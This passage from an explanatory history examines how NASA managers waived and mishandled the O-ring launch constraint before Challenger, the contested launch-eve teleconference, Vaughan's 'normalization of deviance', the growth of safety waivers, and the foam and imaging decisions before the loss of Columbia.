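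The Problem Assessment System database dates the constraint on the nozzle joint to July 10, 1985. Mulloy told the Commission that he had imposed it because erosion of a second ring was new and Marshall did not understand it. When Rogers asked what a constraint meant, Mulloy said that managers had to present the latest damage at the Flight Readiness Review and show whether it was within "our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held. Brian Russell of Thiokol thought it meant a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed the problem was "under control".

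Under Lindstrom's guidelines, engineers had to show that the problem would not happen again. Mulloy asked whether new damage resembled old damage, and Russell asked whether people agreed. A fault that recurs on every flight doesn't meet Lindstrom's definition, but it can meet Mulloy's and Russell's indefinitely.

Mulloy lifted the constraint for six flights in a row. The Commission's table of joint damage shows what inspectors found afterwards.

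| Flight | Launch | Condition of the joints afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 51-F | July 29, 1985 | Signs of heat on the first ring of one nozzle joint |
| 51-I | August 27, 1985 | Erosion in two places in one nozzle joint |
| 51-J | October 3, 1985 | No damage |
| 61-A | October 30, 1985 | Erosion in one nozzle joint, and gas past the first ring in two field joints |
| 61-B | November 26, 1985 | Erosion in both nozzle joints, and gas past the first ring in one of them |
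| 61-C | January 12, 1986 | Erosion in one nozzle joint and one field joint, and gas past the first ring in the other nozzle joint |

Nozzle joints were damaged or heated on five of the six flights. The table lists no further damage to a second ring, so the exact failure seen on 51-B had apparently not happened again.

The database contains a written reason for each of these six waivers. Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor project under Mulloy, said that he or Jim Thomas, who worked for him, had also initialed the entries to show that they had lifted the constraint. For 51-F, the reason was that a leak check confirmed the seating of the second ring. In tests, rings had also survived deeper erosion than a mathematical model predicted for the second ring in the worst case. Mulloy also told the Commission that a stronger leak check had made a repeat unlikely.

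The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, said that the model relied on a line drawn through the average of widely scattered data, so the true erosion could easily be twice the prediction. Mulloy said he had not known this. Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project at Thiokol, replied that the model matched Thiokol's own tests to within about 12 percent. He admitted that it was not very accurate but thought the safety margin was large enough to compensate. The passage that Mulloy read aloud from the 51-F entry at the hearing gave a single worst-case figure with no allowance for error.

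A handwritten note on the last page of the printout read, "constraint can be lifted by project manager." Randy Kehrli, a staff investigator, told the hearing that the note was already there when the Commission received the document. The transcript does not identify the writer or give a date. Mulloy confirmed that he had this authority and that he used it after Wear presented the reasons for flying. He also agreed with Rogers that he both imposed the constraint and lifted it.

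Mulloy had stopped a flight before. After an exhaust nozzle eroded unusually badly on STS-8 in 1983, some people thought that STS-9 could fly with the nozzles it already had, but Mulloy refused. NASA rolled the Shuttle back from the launch pad and replaced a booster segment, which delayed the flight by about two months. A constraint could therefore ground the Shuttle if Mulloy thought the evidence was too weak, but he never thought that about the O-rings.

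### Who knew about the constraint

The Commission found no mention of the constraint, or of Mulloy's waivers, in the briefing papers for any Flight Readiness Review. Timing might explain the omission for 51-F, because its top-level review took place on July 2, eight days before the date of the constraint in the database, but it does not explain the omission in the five reviews that followed. NASA's rules for reporting problems also required Marshall to take launch constraints to Level II. According to the Commission, Levels I and II were apparently unaware of this one.

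Sally Ride asked Mulloy whether he had ever told the higher boards that he was waiving a constraint on the nozzle joint. He replied that he was sure they had covered the recurring damage, but not in those words. The wording was important because a manager who hears that somebody has waived a launch constraint learns that a rule would otherwise have stopped the flight. That manager is much more likely to ask why than one who hears only an engineering opinion that some erosion is within past experience.

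All five Thiokol witnesses told the Commission they had not known Mulloy was formally waiving a constraint for each flight. Yet Thiokol had cited the number of the problem report that contained the constraint. Russell agreed that he must have seen the report but said he had not realized there was a constraint somebody had to waive every time. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission who had formerly been in charge of the Titan rockets, said that neither he nor the officer running that program in 1985 had heard about the constraint, although the Titan had a similar joint.

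The investigators had not known to ask for the record of the constraint, and they nearly missed it. Kehrli explained that they learned of the constraint only after the public hearings had ended. During an interview at Thiokol, one of them found out that the company kept a monthly problem report, and an entry in it referred to Marshall's database. Marshall then searched its files and produced the printouts.

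### How a request to clear old problems became a closure

Marshall and Thiokol held a monthly telephone call about open problems. Russell recalled that on the December 1985 call, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. He understood that the request came from James Kingsbury, Marshall's head of engineering. Russell counted the report with the constraint among these old problems, although it was only five months old.

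Russell told the Commission that engineers normally closed a problem after fixing it and checking the fix. Thiokol was still looking for a permanent fix, but on December 6 Russell sent McDonald a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, including test results, plans for more tests and the work of Thiokol's task force. When Rogers asked why he would close an unsolved problem, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it."

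McDonald sent the request to Wear on December 10. He acknowledged that the seal problems "will not be resolved for some time", but he wanted them off the monthly list. Thiokol was already following them through its task force and the Flight Readiness Reviews, and he thought the monthly report had become so thick that people no longer paid attention to it. He wanted to move people from writing status reports to solving the problem. Roger Boisjoly, who had pushed hard for a fix, supported him and described the change as bookkeeping.

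This was a reasonable complaint, since engineers who report the same problem in three places have less time to solve it. Joseph Sutter, a Commission member from Boeing, was not convinced and asked why Thiokol would not leave such a critical item on the list and "have everybody get bugged by it". Wear gave a better reason for keeping it there. Marshall's quality staff ran the database as a check on the project, so booster managers could not overlook a problem. The task force and the readiness reviews could not replace that check, because the people working on the booster supplied the information for both.

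On December 18, the staff who ran the database entered "contractor closure received". Six days later, Wear wrote to Thiokol about its 20 open problems and complained that "our closure record is very poor". He told the Commission that he had wanted Thiokol to solve problems faster. But Thiokol could easily have read the letter as another request to clear the list, because it came so soon after the December call.

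Wear and Mulloy testified that they had discussed McDonald's request and decided to reject it, but they did not tell McDonald. When Feynman asked which document contained the refusal, Wear said that he had never answered the letter, and "therefore, the system stands". Feynman replied, "Except for the mistake." Marshall's refusal was not on file, so the database staff had only Thiokol's request to work from.

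On January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, they wrote in the reports for both the nozzle joint and the field joint that the problem "is considered closed". They based this on Thiokol's August 1985 plan for improving the seals and on a letter giving the company's reasons for closure. Wear's name was printed in the space for approval, but he had not initialed the entry. Mulloy argued that the problem was therefore still open. Sutter asked whether the people who read these reports look for all the signatures, and Mulloy said no.

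Before earlier flights, a member of the quality staff had reported at Wear's and Mulloy's reviews which problems were still open. No one did so before Challenger's last flight, 51-L. Mulloy and Wear blamed the mistaken closure, but the January 23 entry came too late to have caused the omission, because NASA had held the final top-level review on January 15. The December 18 entry is a more likely cause, since the printout also gives that date for the closure of the constraint.

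The missing reminder may not have changed the outcome. Mulloy told the Commission that he had considered the constraint still in force and had, in effect, waived it for 51-L as well. He had received the reminder before the earlier flights and had let them all go ahead. But because of the mistake, nobody recorded the seventh waiver. The Commission found that Challenger flew "without any record of a waiver, or even of an explicit constraint". This was true of 51-L, although the records for the six flights before it survived.

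### What the exceptions lacked

Headquarters approved the 1983 waiver, but Mulloy never sought its approval for the launch constraint. The Commission mentions no expiry date for the waiver and no event that would have required managers to reconsider it. Apparently, a single approval covered 20 launches, from STS-6 to Challenger's last. During that time, gas eroded more field joints and got past the first ring in one of them for the first time, and Thiokol measured how slowly cold rings recovered. Any of these would have been a good reason to review the waiver. Managers would also have needed to know the reasoning behind it, but the document did not include their belief that only badly fitting joints lacked a backup.

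Mulloy did have to renew his decision about the launch constraint before every flight, and the database entries cited tests. But the condition for renewal was weak, because he could lift the constraint if new damage was within past experience, and every damaged flight added to that experience. Robert Hotz, a member of the Commission, suggested to him that the standard for a safe flight had loosened as the erosion got worse. Mulloy agreed that this was correct for the flight on which the first ring had failed, but added that the stronger leak check had been part of his reasoning.

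Mulloy was therefore applying a limit that changed with the damage, and apparently nobody above him knew he was lifting a constraint. If Marshall had reported the constraint to Level II, as NASA's rules required, the program manager in Houston could have asked why it had to be lifted before every flight.

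## What was recorded on the night before the Challenger launch?

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected freezing weather for Challenger's launch the next morning. Senior officials, who had never heard of Mulloy's launch constraint, had little reason to connect the cold with the O-rings. Thiokol's engineers made that connection and spent the evening arguing against the launch.

Documents survive from the start and end of that argument. In charts prepared for an 8:45 p.m. teleconference, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch. In a one-page fax at 11:45 p.m., it advised NASA to launch. Most of what is known about the three hours in between comes from people whom the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned weeks later. When its chairman, William Rogers, introduced a chronology of the launch decision at one hearing, he cautioned that it was "as accurate as we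 can make it at the present time".

| Eastern time (approximate) | Event | Written at the time | Known from later testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:45 p.m. | First teleconference | One manager's handwritten notes | Whether Thiokol asked for a delay |
| 8:45 p.m. | Second teleconference | Thiokol's charts, with a 53°F limit | Marshall's objections |
| 10:30 p.m. | Thiokol's private caucus | Handwritten notes for a closing statement | Who opposed the launch, and why managers overruled them |
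| 11:00 p.m. | Thiokol's reversal | A one-page fax, sent at 11:45 | Nobody on the line objected |
| 11:30 p.m. | Call to the program manager | No document that the Commission cites | Nobody mentioned the O-rings |

### Two managers hear different things

The first questions about the cold came from Marshall. At about 1 p.m., soon after high winds had forced NASA to postpone the launch by a day, Lawrence Wear asked the Thiokol manager Boyd Brinton whether the company was worried about the cold. Brinton phoned the plant in Utah, where Robert Ebeling called the engineers together. At 2 p.m. the Mission Management Team discussed what a freeze would do to the launch pad's drains, eye-wash stations and fire suppression system, but nobody there raised the O-rings.

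Ebeling then phoned Allan McDonald, who was in Florida for the launch. McDonald learned that forecasters expected a low of 22°F, and about 26°F at the planned launch time. He told Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, and to recommend a launch temperature with reasons. McDonald wanted this to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

Thiokol first explained its worries to Marshall at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office, heard the company recommend a delay, while his boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard it raise "some questions and issues" that the right people should look into. Lovingood therefore proposed that William Lucas, Marshall's director, join the next call, and that Marshall prepare to take the matter to Levels II and I. At 6:30 he phoned Reinartz and said that if Thiokol persisted, they should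 not launch. Reinartz visited Lucas's motel room at about 7 p.m. and described the concern, but he did not recall passing on Lovingood's proposal. He told the Commission that he made the decision not to take the matter to Level II.

Lovingood took notes, which the Commission later printed, and its chronology supports his understanding that Thiokol thought the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. But the notes were private, so Reinartz could not use them to correct his own understanding that evening. If somebody had ended the call by reading back an agreed sentence stating Thiokol's recommendation, Reinartz would have had to accept or dispute it while the engineers were still on the line. Instead, the two managers understood Thiokol's position differently and disagreed about who needed to know, and Reinartz, who was less worried, had the authority to decide.

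### The charts and the 53°F limit

Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida took part in the second teleconference. Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that the preparation was hurried. His colleagues had written some of the charts by hand, and McDonald remembered that not all the charts had arrived when the discussion began.

Boisjoly started with a chart from the August 1985 briefing at Headquarters, which he had left unchanged because he thought it still applied. He then used a handwritten chart to explain the added effects of cold. A cold ring would be harder and less tightly squeezed, and the grease around it would be thicker, so the first ring would take longer to seal. By then the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to take over.

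Marshall asked Boisjoly to put numbers on this, but he could say only that the forecast was "away from goodness" compared with past flights. Somebody pointed out that gas had also escaped past a ring on flight 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the damage on 51-C, at 53°F, had been much worse. He had seen the blackened grease himself, along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. *Presentations and misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) describes the traces on 61-A as light gray and covering arcs of only 30 to 40 degrees.

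Lund then presented the recommendation that NASA not launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or above, the lowest temperature on any flight so far. Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

Marshall's objections are known only from testimony. Mulloy said he had argued that NASA had already accepted a joint that relied on one ring, and that nothing in the charts changed the case for relying on that ring. The participants also discussed two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, in a test device rather than a real joint. George Hardy, by then Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, or, in his own account, "somewhat appalled" by some of the data. He added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

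Mulloy also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. He admitted that he might have said something about not being able to launch until April, but could not remember whether it was during the caucus or afterward. He believed that only the people with him in Florida had heard it.

The 53°F limit was easy to attack because it marked the limit of past experience and no test had shown that joints failed below it. McDonald could see why Marshall objected to it, but not how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lower limit of the motor's qualification. Hours before NASA relied on that written requirement, he and Mulloy disagreed about what it meant. Mulloy said the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because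 so much propellant would stay warm for hours even if the air outside were 100 below zero.

### Half an hour on mute

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately. Thiokol muted its line for about thirty, so nobody at NASA heard what followed.

Boisjoly recalled that Jerald Mason, the senior vice president in Utah, opened the caucus by saying they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson went to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them. Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. About ten engineers took part, and Boisjoly said none of them spoke in favor of launching. Mason then asked Lund to swap his "engineering hat" for a "management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the final decision.

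Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Mason said it had not come across clearly on the call that a ring with 0.125 inch cut out of it had still sealed in tests. That old result did not address Boisjoly's worry that a cold ring would move too late.

Lund gave the Commission a different kind of explanation. He said Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove it was not, and "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Boisjoly had the same impression, but others did not. Robison and colleagues quote Brian Russell of Thiokol, who said the call felt very much like a Flight Readiness Review, and Hardy, who said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours.

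The next morning Rockwell, the contractor that built the Shuttle's orbiter, described a similar reversal. It could not predict where ice on the launch pad would fly at ignition. John Peller, its vice president of engineering, said he had told NASA that Rockwell could not prove the launch was safe, "and normally that's what we were asked to do". The Commission concluded that NASA had appeared to be asking Rockwell to prove the launch was unsafe. Because two contractors reported this within a day of each other, Lund's account is hard to dismiss as an excuse.

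Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have met such a standard. Five of the joints held the next day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Nobody on the call seems to have asked which side had to prove its case. If someone had, Marshall would have had to say openly that it wanted proof of failure, or accept that Thiokol's doubts were enough to delay the flight.

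### What Kilminster left out of the fax

When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read from a notepad, giving Thiokol's reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly was in the room in Utah, but he thought he had already given his view and that managers were entitled to decide. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.

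Cherry's *Challenger* reprints a summary of the page by three statisticians. Kilminster wrote that the temperature data were "not conclusive" for predicting whether gas would get past the first ring, but also that colder rings would be harder and that harder rings would take longer to "seat". So he accepted much of what Boisjoly said about the effect of cold.

Two arguments from the caucus outweighed it. The managers had agreed that the first ring could withstand three times the worst erosion so far, and that if it failed to seal, the second ring would. Three times was generous, since even Mulloy later put the margin at two and a half. The second argument relied on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on three years earlier. In *The Explosion of the Challenger*, Boisjoly counts nine statements on the page and argues that seven of them are reasons not to launch. He was not neutral,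 but the statements about hard, slow rings support him.

Kilminster did not mention that Thiokol had recommended a 53°F limit three hours earlier, explain what had changed, or report that Boisjoly and Thompson still objected. Lucas saw the fax at about 5 a.m. By then he had heard that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F, but he understood that the company and Marshall now had a "unanimous position". He told the Commission he would have objected if he had known almost all the engineers were against launching.

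Boisjoly put his dissent in writing within hours of the meeting, but in his notebook, where nobody deciding on the launch would see it. Back in his office, he wrote that he disagreed with some of Kilminster's statements and hoped the launch would not end in "a catastrophe".

McDonald kept arguing in Florida after the teleconference. He told Reinartz and Mulloy that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had launched a motor outside its qualified range. He gave two more reasons to wait: the ice on the pad and the rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. They told him these were not his concern and that they would pass them on as advice.

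### Why the dispute stayed at Level III

At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, the Level II program manager. They told him that the ships could not reach the boosters quickly and that NASA might lose the parachutes. They also briefly mentioned the ice, but did not mention the O-rings.

Mulloy gave the Commission several reasons for not telling Level II. He said that the cold broke no launch rule, so he needed no waiver, and that Thiokol and Marshall had settled the question between them. The managers of the boosters, the fuel tank and the orbiter solved many problems without telling Level II, and he still considered this one "clearly a Level III issue". Donald Kutyna, the Air Force general on the Commission, asked whether Mulloy would at least mention it to the pilot if he had spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether a wing would fall off. Mulloy replied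 that he had told Lucas, and that Reinartz had been on the call. But Lucas was outside the chain of command for launches, which ran from Mulloy through Reinartz to Aldrich and then to Jesse Moore at Headquarters, and Reinartz did not pass the news on to Aldrich.

The written launch rules help explain why Aldrich heard about the parachutes but not the seals. The rules set an advisory limit on weather in the recovery area, and managers had to discuss any breach of it, but there was no limit on joint temperature. On launch morning, the crew inspecting the pad for ice used an infrared instrument and measured about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the lower end of the right one, where the joint failed. The crew did not report the readings because no launch rule covered surface temperatures.

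Even without a launch rule, there were grounds for reporting the teleconference. Aldrich told the Commission that program requirements clearly called for critical problems to go to Level II and through him to Level I, and the joint was rated Criticality 1. The Commission criticized Marshall for tending to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that Reinartz "may have violated" readiness policy by not reporting the teleconference to Moore. It added that if the engineers had presented their limit as a new launch rule, the program manager would have had to hear them out. Yet Mulloy said he had understood the limit as a new launch rule and had objected to it for that reason. Thiokol withdrew the proposal before Mulloy called Aldrich, but a contractor's attempt to change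 the launch rules overnight was surely still worth mentioning.

Lucas and four Marshall colleagues defended the process after the hearings. "I do not view the process to be flawed," Lucas said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*.

### Cold flights and warm flights

Marshall could make a strong reply to Boisjoly by pointing to flight 61-A, when gas had escaped on a warm day. The Commission explained that this reply was misleading because managers had compared only flights with damaged O-rings and left out those without damage. The flights with damage occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern.

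| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage or heating |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

Suppose that temperature had made no difference, and that the seven damaged flights were scattered at random among the 24. The chance that the four coldest flights would all be damaged is then

(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) = 35/10,626,

or about 0.3 percent. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the Commission chose where to divide cold from warm after it knew which flights had been damaged. The total of 24 also includes one flight without usable data on its O-rings. Leaving it out raises the chance to about 0.4 percent.

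In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, the statisticians whose summary Cherry reprints, used a regression instead of a dividing line to estimate how the chance of damage changed with temperature. They found strong evidence that cold increased it. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have lowered it to about 2 percent. The 13 percent figure is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight. If it is roughly right, Challenger was more likely to survive than not, and even the best analysis would have failed to prove that the motor wouldn't work.

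### Could the engineers have drawn the graph?

In his book *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, a writer on the visual display of data, blamed the launch on the engineers' charts. No chart showed damage and temperature together for all flights. He argued that such a graph would have stopped the launch, because "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers did not have the data, having calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights, 51-C and 61-A. In September 1985 Boisjoly listed the air temperature at each launch among the information the team needed, but he never received it. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough. On 51-C the air was at 64°F, but the rings were at 53°F after several cold days. Somebody would have had to calculate each ring's temperature from the weather in the days before launch.

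Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but Tufte's evidence supports him on this point. Tufte noted that 92 percent of the temperature data were missing from the charts, as you would expect if the engineers had figures for only two of the 24 flights. This evidence also casts doubt on the claim by Dalal and his colleagues that a plot of all seven damaged flights played an important part in the teleconference. That plot was probably made after the accident.

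Robison and colleagues' reply is weaker where they say that Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. It may, but the plot in Dalal's paper uses calculated joint temperatures throughout and shows much the same pattern.

Robison and colleagues are more persuasive about what the engineers feared. Tufte scored all kinds of O-ring damage together, whereas the engineers were most concerned about gas escaping past a ring that had not sealed. To the engineers, the soot on 61-A meant that the joint could leak even on a warm day, and the worse soot on 51-C meant that cold made it leak more. Marshall took the same two flights as evidence that temperature did not matter. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers thought that no Shuttle should fly until Thiokol had fixed the joint, but NASA had decided in August to keep flying, so they argued against launching at any temperature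 colder than they had experience with. Robison and colleagues concede that two flights are weak evidence for a trend. Four ground firings with the rings at 47 to 50°F had gone well.

It was therefore unfair to expect the engineers to produce Tufte's graph in one evening. But NASA and Thiokol had a year after 51-C to compile the temperatures, and the Commission faulted both for never doing so. With a running table of each flight's joint temperature and damage, Boisjoly could have answered the question about 61-A immediately.

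### Would a better record have stopped the launch?

Mulloy and Hardy would probably have learned little from better minutes, because they had heard Boisjoly make his case and rejected it. The House committee put most of the blame on years of poor technical judgment and doubted that telling Moore about the dispute would have changed the decision. The Commission, however, thought the decision-makers would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the Commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had been told of that limit, but he said this after the accident, when it was easier to be sure.

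The argument about ice offers some evidence of what Aldrich might have done, because there a contractor's doubts reached Level II and did not stop the flight. Rockwell took its doubts directly to him at 9 a.m. on launch day. Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice president, remembered saying that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered that Rockwell would not give an unqualified go-ahead but did not ask him to stop. NASA's own engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich decided to launch.

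Thiokol's charts were harder to misread than Rockwell's remarks because they gave a temperature and the company's vice president of engineering had presented them. If Aldrich had received the charts with the fax and the names of the engineers who still objected, he could have asked what Thiokol had learned between 8:45 and 11:45. Judging by the testimony, Thiokol had no new test results.

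## Did NASA need more records or better ones?

Aldrich never received Thiokol's charts, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident based its explanation on gaps like that one. In its view, the officials who approved the launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings or how strongly the engineers objected. It recommended that NASA record its Flight Readiness Reviews and Mission Management Team meetings and write a policy on how managers impose and lift launch constraints. It also wanted the crew's commander, or a representative, to attend the readiness review.

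Ten years later, the sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion from much the same archive. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she explains that she first suspected managers of breaking safety rules under pressure to keep to the schedule, and the waivers seemed to confirm this. She later found that waiving a requirement was itself a NASA procedure, with its own forms and signatures, and that managers had largely followed it. On flight after flight, they had reviewed the damage, documented it and accepted it. If she is right, more records of the same kind would have made little difference, because managers were already using the paperwork to formally accept the risk.

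### How damage became normal

Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". A working group finds that a system departs from what its design predicted. They reinterpret the departure as an acceptable risk, then use it as the standard for judging the next one. The deviance begins in the hardware, and nobody has to break a rule. Only outsiders, or people looking back after an accident, see the result as deviant.

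She divided the process into five steps, which fit flight 41-B in February 1984 well. Engineers found eroded rings in two joints, a sign of danger. Marshall officially acknowledged the risk by opening a problem report. Thiokol reviewed the evidence and calculated how deep the erosion could go. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the next Shuttle flew. A year later, Mulloy used that acceptance as a precedent.

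Vaughan also explained that the warnings alarmed the Commission more than they had alarmed the engineers because the Commission saw them all at once. The engineers had seen them one at a time, often with undamaged flights in between. Some warnings looked weak when they arrived, and others came so often that they seemed routine.

Her second term, "structural secrecy", refers to the way an organization's structure, procedures, patterns of information and relations with regulators systematically undermine people's attempts to know and interpret what is happening, even when nobody is hiding anything. The shrinking O-ring presentations of February 1985 fit this description, and longer reports would have needed even more cutting.

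Vaughan and the Commission agreed that Headquarters had too little information, but they disagreed about what more information would have changed. The Commission thought that informed officials would have stopped the launch. Vaughan's account implies that the engineers' data would have come with Marshall's reasons for accepting the risk, and that Headquarters would probably have accepted it too. The August 1985 briefing supports her account, because Headquarters heard nearly the whole history of the O-ring problem that day and kept flying the Shuttle.

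### Objections to Vaughan's account

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, objected that Vaughan's explanation replaced power with culture. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers did not think a freezing launch was normal and opposed it, but their managers overruled them while an important customer waited on the line. Allan McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), also describes pressure from above that evening.

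Her claim that managers mostly followed the rules also has exceptions. For example, Marshall did not report the launch constraint to Level II. Mulloy may have sincerely believed that he was complying, but he still did not follow the rule. A second reader can catch this kind of mistake.

Some people, such as Leon Ray and Roger Boisjoly, never accepted the damage as normal. In Vaughan's account, their warnings carried little weight because NASA's engineers expected numbers that Boisjoly did not have. Her account has more trouble explaining why people in the same culture saw the danger at all. It works best for the years of reviews before January 1986, while Perrow's objection is a better fit for the evening before the launch.

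### From one waiver to nearly six thousand

Congress, NASA and outside experts had meanwhile started to examine the waivers. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) called NASA's waiver decisions subjective and found few consistent criteria for approving or rejecting waivers. The engineers who had designed a part usually wrote the argument for keeping it. The report found no detailed, independent assessment of these arguments and described some as "emphasizing positive evidence at the expense of the negative".

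The booster joint was its main example. The 1982 rationale cited 1,076 successful tests of Titan joints but left out the O-ring erosion in the Titan program and on the Shuttle's second flight. Nobody updated the rationale as more rings eroded. Managers did document their decision, as Vaughan found, but the document presented only the case for flying. A required section on the evidence against flying would have made those omissions easier to notice.

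The National Research Council also found that NASA waived an average of two launch commit criteria, the rules for conditions during the countdown, per launch. The committee thought this had made waivers standard practice. It proposed a list of criteria that nobody could waive and a shorter list of those that could be waived, with who could waive each one and under what circumstances.

After the accident, NASA required projects to bring an item back to the review board if a part, a test or a procedure changed in a way that could affect a retention rationale. NASA and its contractors also re-examined every critical part and found new ways for parts to fail. But new instructions greatly increased the number of parts rated Criticality 1 or 1R, and the committee warned that this would cause severe problems for the waiver process. Giving all these parts equal attention would leave managers with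 less for the most dangerous ones. The committee asked NASA to rank the parts by how likely they were to fail and how likely the failure was to be disastrous.

The number of waivers kept growing. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that Columbia launched on its last flight, in 2003, with 1,672 waivers on critical systems, twice as many as Challenger. The program had nearly 6,000 waivers across all kinds of requirements. Most had been in effect since a purge that followed the Challenger accident. In 1999, after a nearly disastrous engine malfunction, an independent team had warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made the accepted risks "invisible to space shuttle program managers".

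A manager who spent one minute on each of 6,000 waivers would have needed 100 hours to review them all. Each waiver was a lasting written record of an accepted risk, but there were so many that they obscured the risks they described.

After the Columbia accident, a two-year review cut the number of waivers to about 500. Kelly reported that many of the discarded waivers covered parts that no longer flew or that NASA had redesigned, and that others were duplicates. One type of problem could produce hundreds of waivers. Because most of what NASA removed was obsolete, the 90 percent cut did not make the Shuttle safer by the same proportion, but it left a list that someone could read before a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also wanted an independent body, rather than the program's own managers, to have sole authority to grant waivers.

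### Foam on STS-112

Columbia was lost because of a problem NASA had recorded many times. Pieces of insulating foam came off the Shuttle's large fuel tank on most flights, although the design requirements did not allow this. On October 7, 2002, during the launch of STS-112, a piece broke off the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that connected the tank to the orbiter's nose. The piece dented a metal ring on one of the boosters.

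According to the Columbia board's 2003 report, the group that studied launch photographs recommended classing the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required the program to deal with it before flying again. NASA had used that label for every earlier loss from the bipod ramp that it knew about. This time the program's control board decided against it and gave the fuel tank project an "action" to find the cause. The project's answer was due in December, after the next flight, but the date then slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

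Both entries would have recorded the same foam and the same dent, but only the anomaly label would have required NASA to address the problem before the next launch.

At the readiness review for that next flight, STS-113, the tank project argued that the tank was safe to fly with "no new concerns" and no added risk. It noted, among other reasons, that neither the design nor the way workers applied the foam had changed. The same design, however, had just shed foam. STS-113 flew safely in November.

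Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, and about 82 seconds later a much larger piece of foam from the same area struck its left wing. On January 21, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, looked up the STS-113 argument to see whether it also applied to Columbia. She wrote in an email, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." NASA had accepted the document when it approved the STS-113 launch, though a critical reader needed only a few minutes to find the flaw.

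### The requests for pictures

Engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing, and the board identified three separate requests. The head of the photo group asked a Shuttle manager on the second day of the flight. A manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran Shuttle operations, asked another Shuttle manager. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, sent the third request to his own engineering management.

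Two NASA managers contacted the Defense Department about the pictures. Ham then tried to find out who had a formal requirement for them, found no one, and ended the effort on January 22. Rocha's request had gone through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers took it as something the engineers would like to have. The damage team then learned that it had to show a "mandatory" need. That meant showing that the damage was serious, and the team needed the pictures to do so. Lund had described a similar burden of proof before the Challenger launch.

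Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it.

The damage team presented its analysis on January 24. One slide had a reassuring title about the "conservatism" of the test data, but its last line showed that the foam that hit Columbia might have been 640 times as large as the test pieces (1,920 cubic inches versus 3). The Mission Management Team heard in a brief oral summary that there was no danger to the flight. Columbia broke apart during its return on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

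NASA had recordings of the Mission Management Team's meetings, as the Presidential Commission had wanted, and published transcripts within months. These records made the team's decisions much easier to reconstruct than those of Thiokol's caucus in 1986, but did not help the crew. The team also met only five times during the 16-day flight, although the rules called for daily meetings.

Columbia supports much of what Vaughan wrote, since safe flights had made foam loss familiar. The board used her ideas throughout its comparison of the two accidents, but she had joined its staff and helped write that chapter, so this is not independent support. Ham's email and the shifting due date are stronger evidence because they date from before anyone was trying to explain the accident.

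### The rules NASA adopted

NASA responded by giving engineers, safety staff and medical staff their own line of authority, separate from the managers who are responsible for cost and schedule. It calls the people in this line technical authorities. NASA's directory lists the main rulebook for its space flight programs, NPR 7120.5F, as effective from August 2021 to August 2026, so it covered both of the recent decisions discussed below. In an interim edition of the rulebook, NASA (2024) calls the separation between the two lines the "cornerstone" of program governance.

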